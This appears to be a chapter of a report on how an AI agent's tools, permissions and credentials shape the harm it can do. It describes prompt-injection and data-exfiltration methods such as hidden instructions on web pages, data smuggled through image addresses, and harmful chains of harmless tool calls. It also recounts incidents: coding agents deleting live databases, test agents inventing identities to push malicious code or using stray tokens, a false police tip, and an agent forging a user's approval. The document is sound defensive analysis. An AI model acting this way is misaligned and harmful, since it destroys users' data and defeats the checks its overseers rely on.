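### When the agent has a shell

An assessor can consider every action a calendar tool would enable, since it might have five functions, but she can't do this for a shell, which can run any program the agent can write or download. She has to assess a shell more coarsely. She can assume that the agent will be able to do anything its account on the machine allows, then list the things worth obtaining (credentials, accounts, data, other machines) rather than the commands. This will overstate what a weak model can reach, but that is safer than understating it.

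Even the coarse list may have no end. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer system as a table of who holds which rights over which files, with a set of commands that change the table. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given user could ever acquire a given right. Some commands create new users and files, so the table can keep growing. The procedure for finding the reachable set is certain to stop only if the list of things to obtain is fixed, and an agent that can open accounts, rent machines or start other agents can add to that list.

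Harrison and colleagues stressed that an analyst may still be able to settle the question for a particular system. They also gave a method for a restricted class of systems, though they admitted the class wasn't very realistic. A company can make the question easier to settle by letting the office agent's machine connect only to a short list of addresses, none of which offers accounts or computers. The list of things the agent could obtain is then finite again.

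The assessor also has to know what each action gives the agent, which may not be clear from the action. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that one approved request to rent a cloud computer can return a machine that is only allowed to read the task's data, or one attached to an identity with much broader permissions. The payment records would be the same in both cases. They propose quarantining each new resource until software has checked what it can do. In the notation above, this check happens after the agent gains a resource and before the resource is added to H.

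### Rights that run out or come back

The procedure assumes that things can be added but never removed. Security analysts assume the same when they draw attack graphs, which map the routes an intruder could take through a network. The assumption keeps the graphs to a manageable size, and *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) describes it as reasonable in most cases, though not always applicable.

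Describing what an agent can reach as a set of actions works badly for anything the agent can use up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with authority to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two others, and each buys one, so together they buy two even though each stayed within the limit. A set can record that an agent can buy the item but not how many times, so spending limits also need a running count.

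Another problem is that withdrawing a right does not always end the access it gave. In an example adapted from *ResidualAuth* (2026), an owner gives both Ann and Bob access to a folder. In a second version, Ann has also passed her access on to Bob. The same people can open the folder in both versions, but if the owner withdraws the access they gave Bob directly, he loses access in the first version and keeps it in the second. Similarly, if the office agent has used the deployment key to publish code containing a back door, cancelling the key no longer shuts it out. The company should therefore use the reachable set as a guide to what to fix before an incident. Afterwards, it would have to trace what the agent did and what it still holds. *CreepScope* (2026) suggests examining active tokens, delegated credentials and open sessions.

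### Abilities nobody has seen, and people who say yes

Nobody can observe Abs directly, because a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A reachable set built only from abilities seen in tests may therefore be too small. Sharkey and colleagues hoped researchers would eventually read a model's abilities from its internal workings, but judged the methods of the time inadequate.

The model's ability hardly matters for much of the office agent's table, because publishing code with a valid key is routine work for current models. It matters more for routes that need no key, such as an undiscovered flaw in the publishing system. An assessor might reasonably leave those routes out for a weak model, but not for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI rated its cybersecurity abilities "Critical". Assessors who take the configuration view still need to test the model, since the tests help determine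 how far each agent could get from its starting position.

People are even harder to fit into the sets. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal where it exchanges messages with researchers. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual capabilities were tiny. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that much more advanced systems will be able to persuade or compel people to give them affordances and permissions.

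In the notation, asking for something is a behaviour, and it gains whatever the other person would hand over. But the sets cannot represent how likely that person is to agree. If the assessor assumes that everyone will agree to anything, the office agent can reach whatever the company's staff can reach. If she assumes that everyone will refuse, she leaves out what may be the easiest route, an email from the company's own mailbox asking the IT contractor for an administrator login.

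She can run the procedure under both assumptions and compare the results. If a result appears only when people are assumed to agree, the company is relying on a particular person to refuse. Here that person is the contractor, and the company can tell him to phone the office manager before granting any access requested by email.

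## How the choice of tools changes the harm an agent can do

The office agent would not have reached the customer database if it had only had a calendar and a calculator. Some tools clearly allow more harm than others, and an assessor can roughly score each one. But she can't add up the scores to measure the harm an agent can do, because the harm one tool allows depends on which other tools the agent has.

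### Sorting tools by what they change

Stein sorts tools by their direct impact, using categories from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read data, such as search results for concert tickets on Ticketmaster. Reasoning tools plan, analyse or calculate. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email, transferring cryptocurrency or steering a drone.

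Tools also differ in how much they let an agent access. A narrow-purpose tool works in one constrained environment, such as a single company's booking system, while a general-purpose tool gives the agent access to an unconstrained one, such as the open web or a whole computer.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matches each tool to the occupation it would support, then uses that occupation's score from a US Department of Labor survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Scores above 75 out of 100 count as high. This measure can mislead because it rates the occupation rather than what the tool can do. For example, a tool that processes medical images is rated as high-stakes because of the occupation it supports, even though it can't prescribe a drug.

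Stein doesn't sort tools by whether their effects are reversible, but suggests that a future classification might. This may be the most useful distinction for accidents. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists file tampering and unauthorised money transfers among the irreversible acts that an agent's false beliefs can lead to. Reversibility depends on the environment as well as the tool. For example, the engineer can recover a deleted folder only if last night's backup worked.

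A general-purpose action tool, such as control of a browser, widens the range of possible harm most. An agent whose only action tool adds calendar events can do little worse than fill the calendar with useless entries. An agent with a browser can press any button on any site it can open. Suppose an office manager's browser is logged in to the company's bank, its payroll service and the administration pages of its website. An agent that controls the browser could pay a stranger, change a salary or take the website down, even though nobody installed a payment or payroll tool.

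Narrow tools are also easier to govern, as Stein argues. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks. A browser can download either a file the user needs or malware, and blocking the browser stops both. Someone therefore has to judge individual uses, which takes more work as agents use the browser more often.

### What developers publish and what people install

Stein's study covers tools published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a developer packages one or more tools in a small program called a server, which any compatible agent can use. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from a user, then added servers from Smithery, an online registry. This produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and using a language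 model to filter out projects that weren't servers, Stein had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the tools. To check the labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each sorted a hundred tools without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. They agreed only 72% of the time on how general a tool was, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less reliable.

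No public record shows how often agents call these tools, so Stein used monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python packages, as a stand-in. On this measure, action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rise was steeper for tools published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

People install action tools more often than their share of published tools would suggest. These tools make up 36% of published tools, against 51% for perception tools. General-purpose tools are also installed disproportionately often, making up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads over the whole period. Tools that can act were involved in 94% of general-purpose server downloads, so the most widely installed action tools are often the ones with the fewest built-in limits.

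Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads.

Downloads are a weak guide to what agents do. An installation counts once whether the agent calls the tool a thousand times or never, while a developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may add to the count each time. Stein also credits each installation to every tool on the server, so an agent that only reads files still adds to the share for action tools if its server can also edit them. The 65% therefore reflects what people equipped their agents to do, which is arguably more useful for assessing possible harm than what the agents did.

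The sample also has gaps. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts, and the counts leave out private tools, servers that run remotely, and connectors built into chat products. The counts are also skewed towards developers. IT tools made up about 90% of downloads, compared with 80% of the uses that Smithery recorded. The counts also don't show which accounts and credentials the tools ran with, or whether a person approved each action.

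Action tools generally support medium-stakes work, but finance is the main exception. The number of public servers with payment tools grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in line with the growth of about 36-fold in public tools of all kinds. Stein monitored these payment tools in a trial with UK financial authorities, who worry about transfers that are hard to reverse, especially in cryptocurrency. Many agents might also withdraw money at the same moment and cause a bank run, though Stein describes such system-wide risks as mostly theoretical so far.

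### Three ordinary properties and one theft

A tool that reads a mailbox may supply both the secrets that a thief wants and the message that tells the agent to steal them, even though a classification of single tools puts it near the bottom of the scale because it only perceives. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together make such theft possible.

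A prompt injection can steal data if the agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out. Each of these abilities is ordinary, and many useful agents need two of them. In Willison's example, an attacker emails someone's assistant and claims that the owner wants his password reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. The attacker gets nothing unless the agent can read the email, access the reset messages and forward them.

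This can be written as a product. Let D be 1 if the agent can read private data and 0 if it can't, and define U for untrusted content and S for sending data out in the same way. Theft by prompt injection is possible only if

D × U × S = 1

Giving an agent a tool for sending email doesn't add to the risk of leaking private data if the agent has no such data. But if the agent already reads private files and messages from strangers, a stranger could use a message to trick it into emailing those files out. No fixed risk score for the tool could be right in both cases.

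| Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Example | Theft by prompt injection possible? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A calculator for typed-in sums | No | A wrong answer |
| Yes | No | No | An agent that tidies the company's own files offline | No | It deletes the wrong folder |
| No | Yes | No | An agent that summarises saved public reviews | No | A planted review distorts the summary |
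| No | No | Yes | An agent that posts prepared announcements | No | It posts one too early |
| Yes | Yes | No | An agent that summarises the mailbox for the manager but can't send anything | No | A planted email misleads the manager |
| Yes | No | Yes | An agent that emails invoices from the company's records | No | A customer gets someone else's invoice |
| No | Yes | Yes | A research agent in a browser with no logged-in accounts | No | A web page gets it to post spam |
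| **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **The office agent, with its mailbox, files and shell** | **Yes** | **An attacker gets the company's data** |

The third column is the easiest to get wrong. As Willison points out, any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image, because the data can be included in the web address. A link that the user clicks can carry data in the same way. The mailbox summariser in the table is therefore safe from data theft only if its summaries can't contain such images or links.

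A browser can also give an agent a way to send private data to an attacker. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* include a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by browsing to a malicious site.

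Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works for a product whose tools the vendor chose, but MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and then no vendor is responsible for the combination. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of someone who connects a weather server and a banking server to one assistant. The weather server can't query the banking server itself, but if it is malicious, it can instruct the assistant to do so. Some agents have all three properties from the start. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) finds them in OpenClaw, a personal agent that reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks in late 2025.

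### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three abilities within a session: (A) processing untrustworthy inputs, (B) accessing sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

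Meta illustrates its rule with an email assistant. The developer could let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input. The developer could also run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes its access to sensitive information. A third option is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts its ability to communicate externally. Each option makes the assistant less useful in a different way, and the rule leaves the developer to decide which loss matters least.

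Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes changing state. If a planted email gets the office agent to wipe the customers' bookings, no data leaves the company, so the trifecta doesn't cover the attack, but the Rule of Two does. Willison welcomed the rule for this reason in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). He later added a correction to the post, saying that an agent that combines untrusted input with the power to change state isn't safe even when it has no private data. For example, a web page could get the research agent in the table to fill in forms all over the internet. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

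The order in which an agent uses its tools also matters. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open private files, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens them. An attack has to pass from untrusted content through private data to outside communication, and this design blocks the last step. But Meta's rule applies within a single session, and some agents keep notes from one session to the next. Google's *Focus on Agents* warns that malicious data stored in an agent's memory can lead to persistent attacks. An agent might therefore follow a malicious instruction it saved in an earlier session, even if it opens no untrusted source in the current one.

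### Experiments with combinations

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed by running them that 1,062 could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Only two could do all three, so checking single tools for the full combination would find almost nothing. But 487 could bring in text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, which gives about 37.6 million ways to choose a tool for each role (487 × 406 × 190).

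Most of those combinations will never occur in one agent, and not all of them work. Zhao and colleagues tested ten of them, ten times each, in the coding program Cursor with human approval switched off. A user asked the agent to fetch a web page that contained instructions to collect private data and send it away. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The tenth, which always failed, combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool that creates folders for a music collection. The researchers concluded that attacks work better when the tools have some natural connection.

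They also ran one combination (a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail) with different models, in five programs and with three wordings of the attack. By a count of their results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the file in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The tools made the theft possible, but the model largely determined how often it happened, which is reasonable evidence for those who prefer to assess models.

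Relying on a model's resistance to attack is still less safe than removing the tool. Even if the 75 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes. The attacks also used fixed wordings. Willison's post on new prompt injection papers describes a test by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

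Chains of tool calls can also destroy data. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because the compressed copy contains everything, and then to free up space by deleting all compressed files. Each request seems routine, but after the third the document is gone. The researchers built 483 cases in which every call before the last was harmless on its own. Across eight models, agents completed the harmful goal in 91.2% of cases on average.

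That figure overstates the effect of chaining, which raised the success rate by roughly 20 percentage points both in simulation and on real tool servers. In a comparison on 390 of the simulated cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single request for the final step succeeded 72.8% of the time. The attackers also knew the simulated environment in detail and could invent the earlier part of the conversation. On real tool servers, where they had to discover what was there, success fell to 35.5%, compared with 12.5% for attackers who improvised without a prepared chain. Most of the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025.

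Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and tool interfaces that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. One skill might only find files and another only modify them. In tests of such pairs, the rate of harmful outcomes was close to zero when the agent used the skills separately and reached 33.6% when it combined them. The researchers counted an outcome as harmful only if the test environment changed, so describing a bad action didn't count.

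The risk of a path through several skills can be expressed as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that following it ends in harm. One skill can raise either probability for another. For instance, a reassuring security check can make an agent more likely to install a dangerous program and less careful when it does. Agents can also treat advice as permission. When agents deciding on requests saw earlier comments such as "this request appears documented", the rate of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, although the comments contained no instruction to approve anything.

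Companies that scan each skill separately before installing it would miss much of the risk that comes from combining skills. *CompoSkill* (2026) assembled risky chains from skills that had each passed a security scanner, with success rates of up to 83.3% when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) drew on 4,000 public skills and found that attackers could build malicious chains without modifying any of them.

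### Harm with no attacker

The three-part rule is aimed at data theft, but agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Google gives the example of an agent that accidentally shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike". *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) reports that some agents given innocent but security-sensitive tasks behaved unsafely even in comparison runs with no risky skills installed. For example, they printed sensitive files or ran live checks that the task didn't require.

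Meta concedes that the Rule of Two doesn't solve every problem, including agent mistakes and excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to ordinary security principles such as least privilege. This is fair, since a rule about prompt injection can be good without covering everything else. But a "No" in the table rules out only one kind of theft.

One of Meta's examples for its Rule of Two is a coding agent that can change production systems, the live systems a company depends on, with little human involvement. The agent satisfies the rule because filters keep untrusted text away from it, but it could still delete a live database by mistake. The assessor therefore also has to ask, for each of the agent's action tools, what the worst mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. For a tool that runs commands on a database, the answer depends largely on which account it uses and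 whether that account can also delete the backups.

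## How permissions and credentials set the size of the damage

An agent that queries a database through a read-only account cannot delete a booking, however badly it misreads its task. If it uses an administrator's account, the same mistake can delete the company's bookings and its backups. A better model will make such mistakes less often, but the account still limits how much each one can destroy. Security engineers therefore follow the principle of least privilege, which is older than language models and requires giving each user or program only the access its task needs.

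### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its principles for designing secure systems. Under this principle, a program or user should hold only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from accidents, errors and attacks, so whoever applies it doesn't have to predict which will happen.

The engineer's disk-cleaning agent only needs permission to list folders and to delete files in one log folder. Suppose she runs it under her own account, which takes no extra work. The agent then has every permission she has collected in ten years, so it can also change the website, read the company's customer records and delete the backups, all of which are part of her job.

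The server also can't distinguish the agent from the engineer. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *principal* for whoever receives permissions in a system, and treat the principal as the unit of accountability. An agent on a borrowed account isn't a separate principal. If it deletes the backups, the log will attribute the deletion to the engineer, and she can't revoke the agent's permissions without losing her own.

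People have reasons for giving agents more access than they need. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* points out that narrow credentials need software to manage them and can get in the way of legitimate work. But an agent may well use the extra access. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent built on GPT-5.1 had tools for reading and writing files, which were all its task required, and also a shell. It used the shell in four of ten runs. This is a small sample from one model, and using a shell is not in itself harmful, but the result is a reason not to give an agent an unnecessary powerful tool on the assumption that it will choose a more limited one.

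### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

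One customer typed the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the *compiler* could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy could find nothing wrong with the code that wrote the output. It was correct when it was written, and it "became wrong when we added home files license", his name for the permission to write in the directory. This case clearly supports the configuration view, since a change in permissions made an unchanged program dangerous. Testing the compiler before that change would not have revealed the problem.

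The compiler had the customer's authority to write the customer's files and the company's authority to write the statistics, but it couldn't specify which authority to use for a given write.

An agent running under its user's account can get into the same position. A web server's logs record text that visitors send to it, so a visitor with no account on the server could plant an instruction there to delete the backups. The disk-cleaning agent, which runs under the engineer's account, might obey the instruction when it reads the log. The server would then allow the deletion because the engineer has permission to delete backups.

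A company can also create a confused deputy without any planted text. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes an agent that helps developers across a company and reads its code with the company's own credentials. A developer who isn't allowed to see a certain project can ask the agent to fetch it. The paper recommends credentials that carry only the permissions of the person asking. This prevents the developer's workaround but not the attack through the planted log entry, where the engineer is the person asking and the visitor wants to use her permissions.

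Hardy's solution was to replace programs' general permissions with a ticket for each file, which both identifies the file and proves the right to use it. (Engineers call these tickets "capabilities", a different sense of the word from a model's capabilities.) The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. If the customer had no ticket for the billing file, typing its name would have no effect.

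Tickets would help an agent too, but less than they help the compiler. The compiler's programmers could write code that always used the customer's ticket for the customer's output, but an agent's model chooses a ticket after reading text that mixes the user's request with whatever strangers have written. If the engineer gives her agent one ticket for the log folder and another for the backups, a planted instruction might still cause it to use the one for the backups. Following least privilege, the safe course is to give it only the ticket for the log folder.

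### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output do damage. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces this weakness to three causes. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things the task doesn't require, excessive permissions if its accounts on other systems have too much access, and excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

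OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. Its developer chose a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages, so a malicious email can trick the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, by logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or by making the user press "send" on every message.

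These safeguards aren't equally dependable. If the assistant also has a shell that can read the stored mail credential, it may be able to send mail without using the mail tool. Read-only access still prevents this because the mail service enforces it. OWASP therefore advises developers to have the receiving system check each request rather than rely on the model to decide what it may do. Requiring the user to press "send" works only if she checks what she is sending.

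OWASP also recommends limiting how fast an agent can act. Such limits don't prevent harmful actions, but people have more time to notice a problem if the agent can send only ten emails an hour instead of ten thousand.

### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data. The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential that would allow this,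 found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume with a single request, all in nine seconds.

| What happened | What made it possible | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obtained a Railway token | It could read a file unrelated to its task, where someone had stored the token | Keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read |
| Railway accepted the token for deleting live data | The token covered the whole account | A token limited to staging |
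| The volume disappeared at once | Railway's programming interface had no delay or confirmation step | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it | Deleting a volume also deleted its backups | Backups that the same request couldn't delete |

Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but the permissions it already had that morning allowed it to. Each grant in the table was in place for some other reason.

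Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had made the token for adding and removing web domains and says he didn't know it could delete a volume. He also says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that each is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which a customer could narrow to one environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

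Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token was far too powerful and that its owner didn't know this. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane was wrong to say that narrower tokens didn't exist. But Crane seems to have a point about limiting tokens by operation, because the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they work, and none is for domain changes only. A token limited to staging would still have protected the live database.

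Crane wrote his post while he still believed the data was gone. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers had no record of bookings for people who were arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware reported that Crane got his data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, and the token gave no access to them.

Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. Before that, a person who deleted the volume in the dashboard would have had two days to undo it, while an agent with permission to make the same deletion had no such delay.

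Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. I put little weight on this as an explanation, because a model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer whether or not it is true. The confession does confirm that the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the systems the agent connects to have to do the enforcing, and the table supports this conclusion.

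### Replit

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had a similar experience in July 2025 with a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. By his account, he told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, and it then deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

This agent was building the app with direct access to the live database, so it could delete the records without finding a credential first. The only safeguard was an instruction in the chat. The agent also told Lemkin that rolling back the database wouldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

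Separating the staging environment from the live one is sensible, but PocketOS had already done this and it didn't help. The separation protects live data only if the agent can't reach credentials that also work in the live environment.

### What AISI's agents did with internet access

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the test's scope and directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities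 to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents acted within the access they had. Their open internet connection let them send messages and register accounts as well as fetch tools, because AISI hadn't separated these uses. Anyone with an account on a public code-sharing site can propose a change to a project, but accepting it takes a maintainer's permission. The agent didn't have that permission and couldn't persuade anyone who did to accept its change. AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

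OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI had not granted the token to either agent.

The agents' instructions specified which networks to attack and which systems were off limits, but OpenAI notes that they didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't think this fully accounts for the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had everything they needed.

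The model mattered as well. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. All seven had internet access, so permissions alone can't explain the difference, and AISI arguably learned something about Mythos 5 in particular. The comparison is rough, though, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

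AISI now plans to control network access more finely in these tests, as it already did in its other tests, and to grant access only when there is a positive reason to.

OpenAI describes another incident from the same month, in which its models had internet access by accident. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, told the models that they had no internet connection but had left one open. The invented name of a target happened to match a real web address. One model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials for operating it.

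### A list of forbidden actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe cases, some on US government agency websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

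Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and included a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

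Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Such a list allows anything its writer didn't think of, and a false tip to a murder inquiry is hard to foresee. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, where a system refuses every action that someone hasn't specifically allowed.

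That default limits what an agent can do on the web, where search boxes and booking pages are forms too. A browser that can't submit any forms would be useless for many of the tasks people want agents to do. Anthropic's immediate response was even more restrictive. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations.

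### How often does it happen?

An incident shows that an agent can cause harm in a particular way in some configuration. PocketOS, for example, showed that a coding agent can look for a credential outside its task and use it on live data. Incidents don't show how often agents do such things, because almost nobody reports the runs in which they don't.

Let N be the number of runs in which a route is open, p the share of them in which the agent takes it, and d the share of those that somebody notices and makes public. Then

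expected number of reported incidents = N × p × d

Suppose every such case becomes public, so d is 1, and there has been one report. A reasonable estimate of p is one in a thousand if a thousand agents have worked within reach of an overpowered token, but one in ten million if ten million have. Crane's post is equally good evidence for both estimates.

Organisations that test agents can sometimes supply the total number of runs, N. AISI's figures give a rate of about 8% of runs. Anthropic's review of its own hacking tests, as quoted by Willison (2026), found three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly two thousand times higher, but the models and tasks differed, and so did the kinds of runs included in N. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted every run it reviewed, including many where the network was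 presumably closed and the agent had no opportunity to cause such an incident. Most of Anthropic's runs were presumably of this kind, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs had the relevant permission.

The value of d is uncertain too, even at companies that keep complete records. As Willison notes, Anthropic rechecked its logs only after a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to, and the earliest of the three cases it reported in July 2026 had happened in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives an idea of how much searching such cases can take. PocketOS noticed its loss immediately because the whole database was missing, but a company may never notice that an agent has read a file it shouldn't have.

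AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests. Anthropic thinks the conduct in its hacking tests is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for attacks on strangers' systems, but it is less reassuring about stray credentials, because PocketOS's agent was doing routine work for a paying customer when it searched for one.

### Approval as a permission

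An agent that may delete files without asking has different permissions from one that needs a person's approval first. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, and they valued such rules because they create an opportunity for human judgement. Most coding agents now let the user approve each command, approve a class of commands in advance, or turn off approval requests.

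People asked to approve an agent's actions may not judge each request carefully. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* gives human approval its top rating for security but warns, without measurements, of "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests stop considering them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, but a high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't reading the requests. If two requests in every thousand are harmful, a user who reads everything and refuses only those two will approve 99.8%, while a user who approves everything unread will approve 100%. To find out whether users consider the requests, a tester would have to plant harmful ones among the ordinary ones and count how many the users caught.

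There is better evidence that people tire of being asked for approval. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a reasonable way to supervise an agent that edits a draft, but it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

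Standing approvals carry their own risk, because the user judges one action and also permits others she hasn't seen. The secrets Apiiro found in public code repositories got there through "don't ask again" approvals.

An approval also has to come from a person. The Anthropic agent that forged a quotation from its user got past a check that relied on the agent's own statements. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, such as a message to the owner's phone. A program can do some of the checking instead. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for test environments that blocks an action before it runs if the model seems to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. AISI had given its agents internet access, so a check for unexpected access would not have flagged it.

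Human review worked in AISI's case, where the maintainer refused the malicious code. But the maintainer was judging one suspicious proposal from a stranger. Review is much harder for a user facing her eightieth request of the day from an assistant that has been right all week. Whoever sets up an agent can reduce the number of requests by removing permissions it doesn't need, since nobody has to approve an action the agent can't take.

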